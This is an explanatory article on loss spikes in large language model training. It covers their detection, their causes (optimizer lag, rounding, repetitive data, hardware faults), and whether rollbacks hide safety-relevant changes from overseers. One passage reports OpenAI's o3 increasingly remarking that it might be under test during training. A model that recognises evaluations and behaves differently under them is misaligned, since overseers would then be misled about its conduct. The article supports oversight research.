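# How the handling of loss spikes in large AI training runs can hide safety-relevant changes

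## What a loss spike is and why a safety team might care

To train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, developers use software that feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts each next word, and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to make later predictions slightly better. The measured error is the training loss. Over hundreds of thousands of repetitions, the loss falls, fast at first and then slowly, with occasional jumps that engineers call loss spikes. Engineers have routine ways of getting past a spike, and some of these discard a stretch of training along with it. Whether that also discards anything that matters for safety depends on what a spike is.

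### One training step

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox et al., 2026), an account of a training run that outsiders can check step by step, breaks training down into a forward pass, a gradient calculation and a weight update. The K2 Team, based at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, published the settings and logs for its K2-Horizon models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), which makes them useful for concrete numbers. The largest model has 375 billion weights.

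Each step starts with a batch, which for that model holds about 34 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). In the forward pass the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, at every position in the batch. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that did come next at position $i$, the training loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i .$$

A loss of 0.9, about where this model stood late in the first half of its run, means that it assigned the right token a probability of roughly 41% (as a geometric mean). Guessing uniformly at random among the 250,624 tokens in its vocabulary would give a loss of 12.4.

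Next the software computes the gradient, a list showing, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved a little. The gradient norm is the overall size of this list, and so of the change to the weights that the batch indicates.

The optimizer then changes the weights. Adam, the standard one, keeps two running averages for each weight $w$, one of recent gradients $g$ and one of their squares. Leaving out some refinements, it computes

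$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)g^2, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step length, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The K2 Team set $\beta_2$ to 0.95, so $v$ mostly reflects the last twenty steps or so. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ keeps the steps about equally long whether gradients are large or small. It also makes the step length depend on recent gradients, which causes trouble when gradients suddenly grow.

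The software saves a checkpoint about every 250 steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights, and usually of Adam's running averages, from which training can resume. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its knowledge, took 450,000 steps for the 375-billion-weight model.

### Spikes and phase transitions

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the training loss above its recent level. Spikes vary widely in size and duration. One spike in the *K2-Horizon* logs lasted a single step and peaked at 1.07 against a baseline of 0.89, and training continued unaffected. In another, the loss climbed from about 0.9 to 5.4, which puts the probability of the right token below half a percent, and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. *The Smol Training Playbook*, a practitioners' guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, treats spikes as signs of either a minor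 hiccup or divergence, in which the loss climbs and does not recover.

A phase transition is a rapid, qualitative change in what a model does or how it computes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term broadly in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out which computations happen inside a neural network. They do not assume that a model's behaviour and internal workings change at the same time or in a single jump.

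So a spike is an event on a curve, while a phase transition is a change in the model, and it is easy to find one without the other. The loss depends on the batch as well as on the weights. When the K2 Team switched its largest model to a new mix of training text, the loss went from an average of 0.88 to 1.10 over the first hundred steps. The team had also reset the optimizer, but it warns against comparing the two levels at all, since the text differs. (Confusingly, *K2-Horizon* calls this handover "the phase transition". It has nothing to do with the sense used here.)

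Grokking is the opposite case, where the model changes in an important way but its training loss barely moves. A small network learning modular arithmetic memorises its training examples early, and its training loss stays low from then on. Much later, its error on unseen examples drops sharply.

### What teams do about a spike

Gradient clipping scales an oversized gradient down to a fixed maximum norm before the optimizer uses it, and Google lists it among the common remedies for unstable training. Batch skipping omits the updates from one or more consecutive batches that look abnormal. A rollback resumes training from a checkpoint earlier than the latest one and discards the steps taken after it. Smoothing plots a running average or median instead of the raw loss and does not affect the model.

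Teams combine these methods. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on adjusting the batch size during training, reports that Google met roughly 20 spikes while training PaLM, a 540-billion-weight model. Each time, the developers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the data that had set it off. The team behind OPT, another large model, lowered the learning rate before restarting.

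A team that knows how to make a loss spike go away will usually do so, and study it later if at all, because training runs and idle machines are expensive. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts OpenAI's 2024 spending on the final runs behind its released models at about $500 million. Its percentages imply about $30 million each over a year for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. A model that has diverged is worthless, and the failure can come late. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) describes runs that look healthy for most of training and then deteriorate permanently, after most of the budget has been spent.

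### The worry as three claims

The worry about this practice bundles together three claims that need separate evidence.

1. Some spikes accompany changes in the model that a safety team would want to see.
2. The usual handling removes the record of them.
3. Nobody with a safety remit looks before the record goes.

Deleting the records of loss spikes is a problem only when three conditions hold together. If spikes never coincide with safety-relevant changes, deletion does no harm. If logs and checkpoints survive, someone can examine them later. If a safety reviewer already examines spikes as they happen, deletion matters much less.

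The idea that a spike might mark a change worth noticing goes back to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Olsson, Elhage and colleagues found a small bump in the training loss at the point where models formed induction heads, which are circuits that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. They added that dangerous behaviour could emerge just as abruptly.

Barez and colleagues argue that if a little more training can produce a hazardous skill, tests of intermediate checkpoints offer "limited assurance" about the final model. A developer who tests a checkpoint, finds no such skill and continues training can draw a conclusion about the final model only if skills grow slowly enough for the next test to catch them as they develop. Forecasts that extrapolate from smaller models have the same problem. An abrupt change can also fit within a short gap between checkpoints. In the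 models that Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads formed over a window of about 2.5 billion tokens. At 34 million tokens a step, that would be about 75 steps, well within the K2 Team's 250-step interval, though nobody has shown that the window would be the same width in a model of that size.

This is a good argument for watching training closely, but a much weaker one for focusing on spikes. According to the same survey, most transitions are too small to show in the aggregate loss, so a team could preserve every spike and still miss most transitions. Researchers also dispute how much of the abruptness is real. A model can go abruptly from failing to passing a test that gives credit only for exact answers, even though its underlying probabilities improve smoothly. Barez and colleagues accept that this explains some reported cases but not others, since sharp changes also appear in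 continuous measures.

Pre-training may matter for safety even though developers shape a model's conduct mostly afterwards. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) points to evidence that models resist later training and drift back towards tendencies they picked up in pre-training. If that holds in general, a bad tendency acquired early may be hard to overwrite.

A rollback removes a stretch of training from the final model's history, but records of that stretch can survive. The K2 Team could report that 69% of the spike episodes in the first part of its largest run lay on abandoned branches only because it had kept the logs. Those logs hold numbers such as the loss and the gradient norm, but studying how the model behaved during a spike requires the weights. Weights take up so much storage that the team deletes most older checkpoints, usually keeping one for every 5,000 steps. The missing checkpoints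 matter because interpretability researchers mostly work backwards. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all demonstrations that internal changes come before changes in behaviour depend on analysing a finished model and then returning to its saved checkpoints.

The claim that nobody responsible for safety looks at the spikes is the hardest to check from outside. At the K2 Team, a monitor that tracks only the training loss restarts the run, an engineer decides how far to roll back if restarts keep failing, and the safety check comes at the end of development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes major developers as assessing risks before deployment. Safety staff at some companies may still follow training in private.

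*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators look for concerning behaviour during training runs as well as in the final checkpoint. It cites a rise from 2% to over 20% in remarks by OpenAI's o3 that it might be undergoing a test. This rise occurred during reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. It has no known connection with a loss spike, but it shows that a safety-relevant trait can change substantially within one run.

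### The case that spikes are faults

The opposing view is that a spike is a malfunction of the optimizer, the arithmetic, the data or the hardware, and that a team can remove it without losing anything else. Solid evidence supports much of this view.

The optimizer can cause a loss spike. When engineers increase the batch size partway through training, they usually raise the learning rate too, but Adam's average of squared gradients still reflects gradients from the smaller batch. The updates are too large for the few steps it takes the average to catch up, and the loss jumps. *COPUS* attributes its spikes at batch-size changes to this lag and reports that every spike passed within a few steps without intervention.

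Data can also cause loss spikes. While preparing to train a model called SmolLM3, Hugging Face noticed a noisier loss curve and traced it to software that read each document straight through, so one long, low-quality file of code could fill a whole batch and cause a spike. Hugging Face fixed the problem by shuffling the sequences.

The arithmetic case is the most instructive because Chen and colleagues show that the drift behind the spike carries no information about what the model has learned. The last layer of a language model gives every token a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The Adam optimizer tends to push the average score steadily away from zero, which would make no difference in exact arithmetic. But computers round, and when the scores are large, a 16-bit format can't represent the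 small differences between them that determine the prediction. In the experiments, this rounding error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. Lower precision in the last layer made the failure happen sooner, and 32-bit arithmetic there kept the runs stable for as long as the researchers trained. The models had at most 1.4 billion weights, and the researchers raised the learning rates on purpose to provoke instability. The experiments show that a serious loss divergence can be purely numerical, but they don't measure what share of the spikes in a frontier run are.

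There is also reason to think that a rollback would not hide a real change for long. If the data and the learning rule lead a model towards a new ability, it should reappear when training repeats that stretch. Barez and colleagues review work that supports this. Researchers trained the same model repeatedly from different random starting points, and abilities generally appeared at similar stages, although some runs differed substantially. A rollback of a few hundred steps would then delay the change by about as many steps, and the ordinary tests of later checkpoints would have the same chance of finding it. I would not extend this argument to clipping or skipping, where training continues from the current weights.

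Even a team convinced that its spikes are faults has a reason to keep records of them. Chen and colleagues complain that reverting to a checkpoint, skipping data and changing the learning rate all treat symptoms without fixing the cause. To find the cause, the team needs the loss, the gradients and preferably the weights from around the spike, and a safety reviewer would ask for the same material.

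## Detecting a spike and finding its cause

The training loss varies from step to step because every batch contains different text. Engineers therefore need a rule for how large a jump must be to count as a spike, and that rule also determines which events people learn about.

### Scoring a spike

The K2 Team set out its rule in *K2-V2* (2025), an account of a 70-billion-weight predecessor, and reused it for *K2-Horizon*. For the loss $y_t$ at step $t$, the rule takes a window $W(t)$ of recent steps covering about 1% of the whole run (12,500 steps for K2-V2) and finds the median loss $m_t$ in it. It then finds the median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance between a loss and the rolling median at the same step. The score is

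$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}_t}, \qquad \mathrm{MAD}_t = \operatorname{median}_{s \in W(t)} |y_s - m_s| .$$

For normally distributed noise, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation, so $z_t$ is roughly how many standard deviations the loss is above its recent level. A $z_t$ above 5 marks a spike.

In the single-step spike from the K2-Horizon logs, the loss rose from a baseline of 0.89 to 1.07. The team estimated that this rise of 0.18 was about 15 times the typical fluctuation. A typical fluctuation was therefore about 0.012, and any loss above roughly 0.95 would have counted as a spike.

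The rule uses medians because a large spike raises the average and standard deviation, which makes the next spike look smaller. A median hardly changes as long as most of the window is normal.

For K2-Horizon, the team also grouped flagged steps into spike episodes. An episode starts when the score passes 5 and ends after three steps in a row below 2. In the first 210,000 steps of the largest model's run, half of the episodes on the accepted trajectory (the chain of training segments that led to the final model) lasted four steps or fewer. The median peak was still about 17 typical fluctuations, and the largest was about 950.

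The team uses this score to look back over a run. Erased branches are stretches of training that the team ran and then abandoned. The team scores spikes on these branches against the medians of the accepted trajectory, which are known only after the run has moved on.

### Deciding when to step in

A live monitor can be simpler. The K2 monitor flags a spike when, within a short window of consecutive steps, the lowest loss exceeds one threshold and the highest exceeds a second, higher threshold. The first condition screens out brief jumps, because a single normal step in the window fails it. The second screens out a loss that is slightly high but steady.

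For K2-Horizon's largest model, ten consecutive steps with a loss above 0.97 and a peak above 1.2 trigger a relaunch from the last checkpoint saved at or before the first flagged step. Five steps above 0.95 with a peak above 0.99 only trigger a notification. The monitor runs every 30 minutes, so a serious spike can continue for up to half an hour before it triggers a response.

These settings ignore small spikes by design. The one-step jump to 1.07 would have set off neither test. At a baseline of 0.89, an episode that ends within four steps cannot fill the five-step window, so about half of the episodes would not have triggered even a notification. *K2-V2* gives three reasons: narrow spikes often correct themselves, restarts use compute, and wide spikes were the only kind that had sometimes hurt the model's results on later tests.

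The thresholds are fixed loss values, so they suit only one range of losses. In the second part of pre-training, which used a different mix of text, the average loss started higher and ended at 0.98, so ordinary steps would have exceeded the 0.97 floor. The team acknowledges that it must retune the thresholds when the range shifts. The monitor also tracks only the training loss, so a change in the gradients, the held-out loss (the error on text the model never trains on) or the model's behaviour cannot trigger it unless the training loss changes too.

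OLMo-core, the software that trains the OLMo family of open models, has a monitor that records spikes but never restarts the run. According to *Source code for olmo_core.train.callbacks.stability_monitor*, a step counts as a spike if its loss or gradient norm is more than six standard deviations above the mean of the previous 128 values. The monitor logs the share of recent steps that spiked and a running total for the whole run.

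A threshold based on a mean and a standard deviation rises after a spike, a drawback the K2 score avoids. Suppose the loss has a baseline of 0.89 and typical fluctuations of 0.012, and one step jumps to 5.4. That value stays in the window for the next 128 steps and raises the threshold from about 0.96 to about 3.3, so a second spike to 3 would go uncounted. This method also undercounts the steps in a long spike. If the loss jumps to a new level and stays there, the method flags at most four steps, however high the jump, because after that the raised values have made the standard deviation too large.

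OLMo-core's monitor also saves its spike counts in each checkpoint and restores them when training resumes. After a rollback, the total returns to its value at that checkpoint, so it excludes the spikes on the erased branch. For the first part of K2-Horizon's largest run, a total kept this way would have left out the 69% of spike episodes that were on erased branches, although they could still appear in the step-by-step logs.

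Published spike rates are hard to compare because each depends on the rule used to detect spikes. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) describes the OLMo 2 team's spike score as using only the gradient norm, with a limit of seven standard deviations and a window of 1,000 steps. A model can therefore have a low score and many loss spikes, or the reverse.

### Adam's shrinking average

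Researchers have several well-supported explanations for spikes but don't agree on how much each contributes in large runs. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists the mechanism behind spikes in large pre-training runs as an open problem.

The most developed explanation of loss spikes involves $v$, Adam's running average of squared gradients. When a layer has learned most of what it can, its gradients become small and $v$ shrinks with them. If a larger gradient follows, Adam divides by the square root of a $v$ that is still small, so the update is too big.

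*A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) described an early version of this at Meta, based on models with 7, 30, 65 and 546 billion weights. The two smallest models trained without explosive loss spikes, the 65-billion-weight model had moderate trouble, and the largest had prominent spikes.

In the largest model, the gradients of some early layers had fallen below $\epsilon$, the tiny constant in Adam's divisor, so those layers had almost stopped changing while the later layers kept changing. Eventually, reducing the loss on a new batch required changing the early layers, and their gradients rose above $\epsilon$. In a simplified form of the update, $g/(|g|+\epsilon)$ with $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, a gradient of $10^{-9}$ produces 9% of a full-sized update, and a gradient of $10^{-7}$ produces 91%. Once a layer's gradients rise like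 this, nearly every weight in it takes a full step at once, in a direction that has little to do with reducing the loss. This makes the next gradient larger still, and a chain reaction follows.

The theory also explains why the loss recovers, because large, varied gradients soon refill Adam's averages. It doesn't explain why the loss sometimes fails to come back down. Molybog and colleagues blamed Adam partly because every large run used it or a close variant, and they said a comparison with a different optimizer was still missing.

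Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, made the account more exact. They started with a single weight $\theta$ and the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\theta^2$, a valley whose steepness depends on the curvature $\lambda$. Plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ turns $\theta$ into $(1-\eta\lambda)\theta$ at each step. The weight approaches the bottom only if $|1-\eta\lambda| < 1$, which means

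$$\lambda < \frac{2}{\eta}.$$

Above that limit, each step overshoots the bottom and lands farther up the other side. With Adam, the quantity that must stay below $2/\eta$ is roughly $\lambda/\sqrt{v}$. Training can therefore become unstable because $v$ has shrunk, even if the valley keeps the same shape.

Adam's other running average, the momentum term $m$, raises the limit by a factor of $(1+\beta_1)/(1-\beta_1)$, or 19 at the usual $\beta_1$ of 0.9. For a curvature of 1, spikes should therefore begin when $\eta/\sqrt{v}$ reaches 38. In the experiments, they began almost exactly at that value, whatever the learning rate.

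Crossing the limit briefly does little harm, but damage occurs when $v$ responds too slowly to growing gradients. One run crossed the limit at step 782 and its gradients began to grow, but $v$ kept falling until step 845 because the old, small gradients still outweighed the new ones in the average. When Bai and colleagues made both of Adam's averages respond much faster, the loss oscillated slightly but did not spike.

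A real model's loss curves in many directions, and exceeding the limit in one of them is not enough to raise the loss. The researchers therefore measured curvature along the current gradient. In a language model of about 10 million weights, all seven spikes matched periods when this curvature stayed over the limit for three steps. They then trained a 187-million-weight model on 100 billion tokens and saw the curvature cross the limit at a representative spike. Lowering $\beta_2$, which shortens the memory of $v$, made spikes less frequent.

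This is strong evidence that Adam can cause spikes without bad data or faulty machines. There is weaker evidence that it causes most spikes in frontier runs, because the proof covers only one weight and the curvature measurements take a great deal of compute for models much larger than 200 million weights. Lowering $\beta_2$ may help, but it does not prevent all spikes. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that lowering it stabilised training with LAMB, a relative of Adam, though the published comparison run also arranged its layers differently. The 546-billion-weight Meta model and all the K2-Horizon models used a $\beta_2$ of 0.95, well below the common default of 0.999, and several of them still spiked often.

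### Rounding and runaway scores

The arithmetic faults that Chen and colleagues studied also begin with Adam. In the last layer, which scores every token, the gradients for all the tokens sum to zero. An optimizer that scaled them equally would leave the average score unchanged. But Adam divides each gradient by its own $\sqrt{v}$, and common tokens have very different values of $v$ from rare ones, so the scaled gradients no longer sum to zero and the average score drifts.

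Rounding turns that drift into errors. The usual 16-bit format for training, bfloat16, keeps about eight significant binary digits. Its values are half a unit apart between 64 and 128, and four units apart between 512 and 1,024. Changing one token's logit by half a unit changes its probability relative to another token by a factor of about 1.65, and changing it by four units does so by a factor of about 55.

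Chen and colleagues measured the error by computing the final scores from the same internal state in both 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, then comparing the scores and the resulting probabilities. They trained models of 28 million weights on 16 billion tokens, far more than a model that size would normally get. Even a partial increase in precision helped. Models that kept a 32-bit master copy of the last layer's weights but did that layer's calculations in 16 bits lasted longer than models that used 16 bits for everything in that layer.

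This mechanism explains slow, permanent failures better than brief spikes. The same researchers also produced short spikes that recovered. These spikes largely disappeared when the layers that rescale the model's internal signals had adjustable strengths, as they do in many current models. Skipping the batches that triggered the spikes only delayed them.

A similar problem can arise in attention, the part of a model that decides how much each token draws on earlier ones, because attention scores can also grow too large. Marin, an open project training a 32-billion-weight model in 2025, tolerated repeated spikes until one left the loss on a higher plateau. The team then added QK-norm, which keeps the scores in range by rescaling the two sets of numbers that attention multiplies together. The model took about 6.5 billion tokens to recover, after which its loss was slightly lower than before,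 and the team considered the problem fixed. This suggests that the attention scores were the cause, although the team also warmed the learning rate up again from a low value at the same time.

### Repetitive text

Some spikes occur on batches with obviously strange text. In the batches behind its spikes, the OLMo 2 team found many long passages that repeated one short sequence (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). The team removed every document in which a sequence of 1 to 13 tokens repeated 32 times or more, and as a further safeguard excluded such passages from the loss. Gradient spikes became clearly less common but did not disappear, and the slow rise in gradient norm that had accompanied the instability continued.

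The same repeated sequence could cause a spike in a large model but not in a small one, or with the data in one order but not after a reshuffle. Sequences that coincided with a spike also appeared in batches that trained normally. Google had seen something similar with PaLM. According to Molybog and colleagues, its developers later fed the skipped batches back to the model, and the spikes did not return.

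The K2-Horizon team trained two pairs of models on identical batches in identical order. The 7-billion-weight model had 509 spike episodes and its 32-billion-weight partner had 105, including those on erased branches. In the other pair, the 3.7-billion-weight model had 226 and the 36-billion-weight model had 33, although both used the same peak learning rate. The text alone therefore did not determine the number of spikes. The comparison does not isolate what made some models steadier, because they differed in design as well as size.

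*Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (2026) draws the same distinction between spikes and ordinary noise. The small ups and downs of a loss curve repeat whenever the data order repeats, even if the model starts from different random weights. Spikes depend on the starting weights as well as the data order. A strange batch is best seen as a trigger whose effect depends on the state of the model and the optimizer.

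### Hardware that miscalculates

Silent data corruption occurs when a faulty chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues) cites Meta's count of six interruptions from this cause in 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two during Gemini's training.

The researchers obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired each with a healthy one. Both machines in a pair trained the same model with software that guaranteed identical results on working hardware, so any difference came from the fault. In pre-training, the loss curves looked identical while the weights drifted apart. The error in a single step's gradient was at most about 5% of the size of the correct gradient.

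Spikes did appear when Ma and colleagues trained an existing model further on specific tasks. On one reading-comprehension task, the loss spiked sharply on some faulty machines and then recovered. On another machine, a spike near the end of training left the model with zero accuracy, compared with about 91% on healthy hardware. Other tasks on the same machines showed no spikes.

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, injected faults by flipping bits inside matrix multiplications. The effect depended heavily on where the fault occurred. Some faults in the forward pass caused small loss spikes that vanished at once and looked just like normal training. Others raised the largest attention score to between 3,000 and $3 \times 10^{20}$. Faults in the gradient calculation could raise the gradient norm from about 2 to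 between 100 and $10^{19}$. These tests used one processor, models of up to 1.3 billion weights and far more faults than a real cluster would have, so they show what a fault can look like but give little evidence of how often one causes a spike.

Errors can also corrupt training without causing a spike. In its tests of permanent faults, *LLM-PRISM* (2026) found that the loss often looked normal while this was happening. *TrainSDC* (2026) adds that the size of the first disturbance does not reliably predict lasting damage, since some large errors fade while some smaller ones persist.

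### How much warning the gradient gives

If some measurement reliably changed before the loss spiked, a team could save the model's state in time to study the spike from its beginning. Reports differ on whether such a signal exists. The OLMo 2 team found that its more dramatic gradient spikes often came before loss spikes. Marin reported that spikes in the update, the change the optimizer makes to the weights, always came before loss spikes.

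The K2 Team tested the idea by modelling the chance that a spike would begin at each step of the largest run, given the gradient norm over the preceding steps and controlling for how recently the run had spiked or restarted. The norm over the last ten steps clearly predicted spikes, but the norm 11 to 100 steps earlier added nothing measurable. A rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the gradient norm over the last ten steps multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9 in the first part of the run and 1.8 in the second. The team suspects that even this ten-step signal may be the start of the spike itself.

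These findings conflict less than they seem to. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* and Marin's account don't state how far ahead the warning came, and a lead of a few steps would fit all three findings. If bad updates cause the spikes, they will also always come first, because an oversized update at one step can affect the loss only at the next. Molybog and colleagues saw this in the 546-billion-weight model, where gradients in the early layers jumped one step before the loss.

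The largest gradients dominate the overall norm, so it can hide a large change in a single layer. If one layer's norm rose from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ while the norm of the whole model was 0.1, no ordinary log would show the difference. A rise of that kind set off the chain reaction in the Meta model. Bai and colleagues even saw the gradients in some layers shrink before a spike. The K2 result is good evidence against using the overall gradient norm as an early warning, but it does not cover the norms of individual layers or the size of the updates.

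Even a real signal would produce many false alarms. In the first part of K2-Horizon's largest run, a spike episode began about once in every 2,500 steps on the accepted trajectory. As a rough guide, a rise of three standard deviations would multiply the odds by about seven, but the chance of an episode beginning at any one step would still be well under 1%. Molybog and colleagues also saw gradients jump with no loss spike afterwards. Ten steps' notice is enough for software to save a checkpoint, but too short to help a monitor that runs only every half hour.

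### Telling the causes apart

The loss curve alone rarely shows what caused a spike, so the useful checks involve repeating part of the run and changing one thing at a time.

| Suspected cause | Check | Result that supports it | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware error | Repeat the step with the same weights and batch, preferably on other machines | The abnormal values disappear | Checkpoint with optimizer state, data order, random seeds |
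| Repetitive or damaged text | Read the batch, then replay it from a different checkpoint | The spike returns from other starting points | Which documents were in each batch, a second checkpoint |
| Adam's lag | Compare $v$ with the current squared gradients in each layer, then replay with a lower $\beta_2$ | $v$ keeps falling while gradients rise, and the replay is calmer | Optimizer state, gradient norms by layer |
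| Rounding in the last layer | Recompute the final scores in 32-bit arithmetic | The error grows in the period before the spike | Several sets of weights and a sample batch, or the error logged during the run |
| Runaway attention scores | Plot the largest attention score over time | A sustained climb before the spike | The largest attention score at each step |

Repeating the last step is the best check to start with because it takes the least compute. Altenbernd and colleagues also used it as a remedy. When their detector flagged a suspicious update, recomputing the step largely removed the harm. Ma and colleagues concluded that recomputation may be the most reliable test, after a checksum method raised frequent alarms on only one of their 15 faulty machines. A permanently faulty chip can repeat its mistake, so it helps to rerun the step on a second machine.

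The attention score can indicate two different causes. It changes smoothly in healthy training, so Altenbernd and colleagues treat a sudden, enormous jump as a strong sign of a hardware error. A gradual climb suggests that the model needs something like QK-norm.

Repeated spikes can also help identify the cause. K2-Horizon's run spiked repeatedly near step 199,500, so a one-off hardware error was an unlikely cause. A replay from step 196,000 then passed the same point without a spike. If the replay used the same batches, the text alone did not cause the spikes, and the state of the weights or the optimizer must have contributed.

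That episode also shows how quickly the evidence can disappear. To reproduce a spike, a team may need a checkpoint from just before it, including Adam's running averages, because a replay from further back can miss the spike. Once the K2 Team has deleted the nearby checkpoints, it may still have logs of when the spike happened and how large it was, but it may be unable to reproduce the spike from the nearest one left.

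## Judging whether a spike marks something the model learned

Even when the cause of a spike is known, the model may have learned something at the same time. A spike and a new ability can coincide because the spike helped produce the ability, because one underlying change produced both, or by chance. To tell these apart, researchers remove one and check whether the other still occurs. So far they have done this mostly in small models.

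### Induction heads

An attention layer contains several heads, each of which learns its own way of choosing which earlier tokens to draw on. An induction head searches the text for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If "Mrs" was followed by "Dursley" before, the head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". This normally takes two heads in different layers, so a model with a single layer usually can't do it. The first head copies information about the preceding token into each position, and the second searches that information for a match with the current token.

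Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training, the largest with 13 billion weights. They measured in-context learning, which is how much a model's predictions improve as it gets further into a text, by comparing the loss at the 50th token with the loss at the 500th. Early in training the gap was below 0.15. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, while induction heads were forming, it rose to about 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training in models of every size with more than one layer. A gap of 0.4 means the right token gets about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

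The training loss shows a "bump" there, but the word is misleading because the loss does not go up. It falls more steeply than it did just before or does just after, and this is the only stretch of training where the curve stops flattening out. (One of the small models also had a real upward spike, which Olsson and colleagues list among their unexplained curiosities.)

Two experiments suggest that the induction heads, the bump and in-context learning are linked. In one, the researchers altered the architecture so that a head could match on the preceding token without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models then showed the jump in in-context learning for the first time, and two-layer models showed it sooner. In the other, they switched off heads one at a time and found that almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models came from the induction heads.

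The evidence for large models is thinner. The full-scale models have no switching-off experiments and only about 15 saved snapshots each, at intervals that double. For the four smaller models in that series, just one snapshot, at about 4.3 billion tokens, falls inside the window. Changes can easily seem to happen together when the snapshots are that far apart.

Induction heads visibly lower the average loss because repetition is so common in text. Olsson and colleagues point out that most behaviours people care about, such as arithmetic, would have a tiny effect on the loss curve. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and the probability the model gives the right answer rises from 10% to 90%. The loss on those tokens falls by 2.2, which lowers the average loss by only 0.0002. In the largest K2-Horizon run, the loss typically fluctuated by about 0.012 from step to step, more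 than fifty times as much.

Average loss can also hide a change for the worse. As induction heads formed, models got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in a passage where "Mrs" had always preceded "Dursley". *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a larger reversal, in which a model fell below chance on a two-choice test and then recovered, while its loss on a fixed text sample kept falling.

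*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) looked at the jump more closely in a two-layer model. In each example, the model saw two handwritten characters with randomly assigned labels, then had to label another instance of one of those characters. With five possible labels, blind guessing would be right 20% of the time. The model soon learned to choose between the two labels shown in the example, which gave 50% accuracy, and then stopped improving for a while. When induction heads formed, the loss dropped suddenly from about 0.69 to nearly zero.

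The researchers identified three component circuits by holding parts of the network fixed throughout training. Each circuit developed smoothly, and the apparent jump seems to come from how they interact. Gradual changes inside the model can therefore produce an abrupt fall in the loss, at least in a task this simple.

### Grokking and slingshot spikes

Grokking supports the worry better because the training loss does spike. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) trained a model with about 450,000 weights to divide modulo a prime number. (Modulo 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 times 2 is 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7.) The model got nearly all its training problems right by about step 300, but its accuracy on unseen problems began to improve only after 100,000 steps.

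The training loss was low for much of that time, but it spiked repeatedly. The weights of the last layer grew quickly until the loss spiked, then stopped growing, and after a while the cycle began again. Thilak and colleagues called this cycle a slingshot. The model's internal features barely changed while the weights grew, then changed rapidly around the spike. Accuracy on unseen problems often jumped at the same point.

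The researchers trained these models without weight decay, a common setting that shrinks the weights slightly at each update. In that set-up, grokking happened almost only alongside slingshots. When they raised Adam's $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$, the spikes disappeared, and the model still showed no sign of generalising after 500,000 updates.

A larger $\epsilon$ also shortens every step that Adam takes when gradients are tiny, whether or not a spike follows, so the experiment can't separate the effect of removing spikes from the effect of taking shorter steps. Thilak and colleagues also reported that with weight decay the model reached similar accuracy on unseen problems much sooner and without any clear slingshots, so it did not need the spikes to learn the task.

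Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed the explanation of the spikes in *Grokking or Glitching?*. They confirmed that in modular division each spike came with a step up in test accuracy, which eventually reached 100%. The spikes disappeared when they computed the loss in 64-bit numbers (float64) and changed nothing else, leaving the weights in 32-bit numbers.

### The rounding error behind the slingshots

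Once a model has memorised its training examples, it can still lower the loss by becoming more confident, so it keeps raising the score of the right answer relative to the others. If $z_t$ is the score of the right answer and $z_j$ are the scores of the wrong ones, its lead is

$$M = z_t - \ln\sum_{j \neq t} e^{z_j}.$$

The model gives the right answer a probability of $1/(1+e^{-M})$, and the loss on that example is $\ln(1+e^{-M})$. Once $M$ passes about 16.6, $e^{-M}$ is so small that adding it to 1 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic gives exactly 1.

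*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives an example with three possible answers, where the right one scores 9 and the wrong ones score −9 each. $M$ is 17.3, so $e^{-M}$ is about $3 \times 10^{-8}$. The usual software adds that to 1, rounds the result to 1, and reports a loss of exactly zero. The gradients are as follows.

| Answer | Score | Correct gradient | Gradient from the usual 32-bit calculation |
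|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 9 | −3.05 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
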